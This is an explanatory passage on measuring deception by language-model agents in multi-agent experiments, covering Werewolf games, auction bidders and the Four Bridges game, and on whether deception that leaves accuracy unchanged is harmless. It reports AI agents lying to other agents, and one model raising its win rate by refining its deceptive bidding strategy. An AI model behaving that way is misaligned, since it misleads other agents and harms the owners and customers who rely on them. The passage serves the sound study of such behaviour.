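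*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured suspicion this way in 100 games of Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated their suspicion of it from 0 to 1. Brier scores by role ranged from 0.26 to 0.29, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

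Suspicion also often fell on the wrong players. The Doctor, who protects others from the werewolves, attracted an average suspicion of 61%, compared with 53% for the werewolves. The Seer, who can secretly learn other players' roles, attracted 55%. Perhaps the Doctor and the Seer attracted more suspicion because both have good reasons to withhold information. Suspicion of the werewolves did rise during the games, from about 52% to 62%.

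These scores are reliable only if the speakers reported their own honesty accurately. The speakers marked 69% of all statements as deceptive, including many by ordinary villagers who had only been cautious. The paper's figures for the werewolves are also inconsistent. The summary reports deception in 31% of their turns, but the detailed results report it in 56 of 74 statements.

### If accuracy did not fall, was the deception harmless?

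Suppose an owner tests a system and finds that it gets 60 of 100 questions right both with and without a dishonest advisor. The deception may still have done harm that the test was too small to detect. If the solver lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −11 to +11 points, so the lies could easily have lowered its true accuracy by several points. To show that the harm is negligible, the owner has to decide how large a loss would be tolerable and test enough questions to rule out a larger one.

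Even a precise result of zero applies only to the solvers tested. At the same rate of lying, deception succeeded in 6.5% of conversations with distrustful customers and 21% of those with trusting ones, so results from wary solvers are weak evidence about less wary ones. A solver can also reject a lie and still pass it on, for example by copying the advisor's message into notes that another agent reads. *HARP* (2026) therefore measures both local harm, which covers only the agents under attack, and global harm, which covers every agent that took part. Comparing the two shows how far the damage spread.

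The source may also improve. Ying and colleagues let each bidder review one session and rewrite its own strategy. Among bidders with permission to deceive, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite, while the share of its sessions with a lie rose only from 94% to 98%. An owner who saw only the first results might have decided that Qwen's lies didn't matter. The rewrite may also have made the bids more persuasive in other ways, so better lies may not explain all the extra wins.

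Accuracy may have stayed level only because the solver worked harder. Mahmud and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 mini had normal accuracy but a negative payoff because it spent so much on checks. If an agent keeps its 60% accuracy by doubling its computation or taking an extra hour, the lies still waste its owner's computing resources or time.

Suspicion can persist after the lie and reduce the influence of honest sources. The *Four Bridges* game, in which honest agents warned others about a dangerous room, shows how little an honest source may achieve when listeners doubt it. Casey and colleagues found that at least one other agent still entered the room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent openly named it, compared with 95% of all other runs. A test that ends after the dishonest advisor's last hint can't detect this kind of lost influence.

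The owner of a system still cares about outcomes, which is a good reason not to rely on counts of attempted deception. Many lies that nobody acts on may do less damage than one that empties an account. In *Four Bridges*, the rate of deception ranged from 6% to 100% between models, but at least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94% of runs overall. Choosing the most honest model there would have done little good unless the other agents also learned to believe it.

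But the objections are also about outcomes. An owner would want to avoid extra work, losses to other solvers, later losses and ignored good advice, and average accuracy on one test doesn't measure these. If the owner has measured them and found no loss, and no answers became consistently worse, it is reasonable to call the deception harmless in that system for as long as its sources and solvers stay the same.

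The other measures help with different decisions. The rate of attempted deception is useful for choosing or training a source, because it can reveal a problem while the solvers are still wary enough to avoid harm. The share of lies that a solver acts on is useful for choosing or training the solver, if the test also includes honest hints. Someone deciding whether to add a warning or a checking step needs to know how much harm it does when sources are honest, and how common liars are. Lost answers matter most when each one affects a different person, since a customer who is wrongly denied a refund gains nothing if the agent is more careful with the next customer.
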